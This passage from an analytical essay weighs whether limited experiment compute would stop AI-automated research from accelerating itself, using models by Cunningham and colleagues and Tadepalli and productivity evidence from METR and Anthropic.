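Early evidence on AI research labour also shows diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, and their budget covered both inference and experiments, so the test doesn't show how they would do with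 a fixed experiment budget.

Even a lab with enough compute for experiments might be limited by the compute for its final runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capabilities equal the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A and T are both 10, capabilities are 100. Doubling A to 20 without a larger training run leaves capabilities at 100. If the lab halved its final run to free compute for the experiments that improved A, capabilities would fall to 25. In this case, moving compute from final runs to experiments would be a mistake. However, algorithms may favour large scale partly because labs have had plenty of compute to scale up, and a lab with a fixed supply might look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs.

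### How two recent models treat experimental compute

Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute as an input to research, along with human labour and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. They warn that if AI capabilities and experimental compute are strong complements, better AI will add less and less to research.

Their numerical estimate can't test this warning because it combines all three inputs into one measure of research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. On that basis, they calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%.

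For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% for each of the 16 index points Claude gained between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that a gain in labour productivity usually raises research output by less. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity is 1, the 9% becomes about 3%. Including experimental compute in this way therefore puts the estimate further below the threshold.

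*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model and counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI learns to do more research tasks fast enough and also becomes cheaper to run fast enough on the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says that this is not the probability of an explosion, and that experimental compute is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks the model omits.

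Leaving out experiment compute could change whether his efficiency condition holds. The condition requires efficiency growth divided by the growth of research inputs to exceed 1. Counting only labour, he gets 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Counting experiment compute as well raises input growth to 1.15, a rate he uses only as the top of his range. The ratio then falls to 0.8, and the condition fails. This calculation reflects only past growth in experiment compute. Holding that compute fixed in the future would make an explosion even harder.

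Tadepalli also finds that learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. His elasticity describes how easily one research task can replace another, and he uses Whitfill and Wu's results only as indirect evidence for it, so the finding doesn't mean that compute limits are unimportant.

### A large experiment budget doesn't make the next experiment valuable

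The value of more compute depends on what the next experiment would add, which a lab's total compute use doesn't measure. The 90% of development compute used outside final runs therefore doesn't show that experiments limit progress.

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 experiments that cost $2 million each. They are worth $6 million on average, but the last one is worth only the $2 million it cost. Another 1,000 experiments would be worth less than the $2 billion they cost, because the lab has already run the better ones. Using the average to estimate their value would give $6 billion, which is far too high.

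A lab's spending can indicate the marginal returns to compute and labour if the lab minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input grows by 1%. If experiment compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, 1% more compute adds about 0.67% to effort, and 1% more labour adds about 0.33%. This calculation requires compute's share of all research spending, including salaries, so the 90% figure can't be used here. Labs also may not minimise costs, since they book chips more than a year ahead and can't always hire the people they want. In that case, the shares reflect at best what the lab believed the inputs were worth.

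Even accurate shares don't determine the elasticity. In the worked case above, if the two inputs have the same price, compute accounts for half of initial spending in every column. Yet the effect of multiplying labour by ten ranges from no increase in effort to a 4.6-fold increase, depending on the column.

According to an automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, giving compute a weight of two thirds cuts the returns to additional labour about threefold, to below the level needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. This assumes an elasticity of 1, so compute can slow or prevent such an acceleration without being a strict complement to labour.

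Changes in spending are better evidence than totals of where a lab expects the next dollar to be most useful. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share can't have started above 1%, so it may still be small. But OpenAI apparently expects more coding labour to be useful even if it means running fewer experiments. If extra labour had no value without more compute for experiments, OpenAI would have had little reason to use those chips for coding inference instead of experiments.

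### Anthropic's code and its rate of progress

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

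A limit on experiment compute would explain this. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, effort can't double however much labour Anthropic adds. But in the worked case, effort doesn't double at higher elasticities either unless research labour grows a great deal. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now spend none, they can do twice as much research, which raises effort 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.47-fold at 2.58. The finding would be evidence of complementarity only if labour had become about four times as productive, because effort should then have doubled at an elasticity of 1.

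That much productivity growth is doubtful. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and self-reports may overstate the gains. Lines of code are an even worse measure, since 80% of the lines could be the easiest 80% of the work.

The extra labour may also have gone into weaker ideas, or into keeping progress steady as ideas get harder to find. An experiment prepared in May may not improve a released model until months later. Anthropic's compute also grew very quickly over the same period, which makes it hard to attribute any particular gain to AI. The lack of a clear doubling also doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up.

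Data on how long experiments that are ready to run wait for chips would help separate these explanations. The queue should have grown as coding got faster if compute was the limit, but stayed short if researchers lacked good ideas or time to interpret results.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would indicate the weights fairly well but the elasticity poorly, since doubling labour gives similar results at elasticities of 0.5 and 2.58. They also propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, possibly using AI agents as the labour to save money. If some teams had ten times as much labour as others and the same compute, they would produce 1.8 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.6 times at 2.58, a difference that should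 be obvious.
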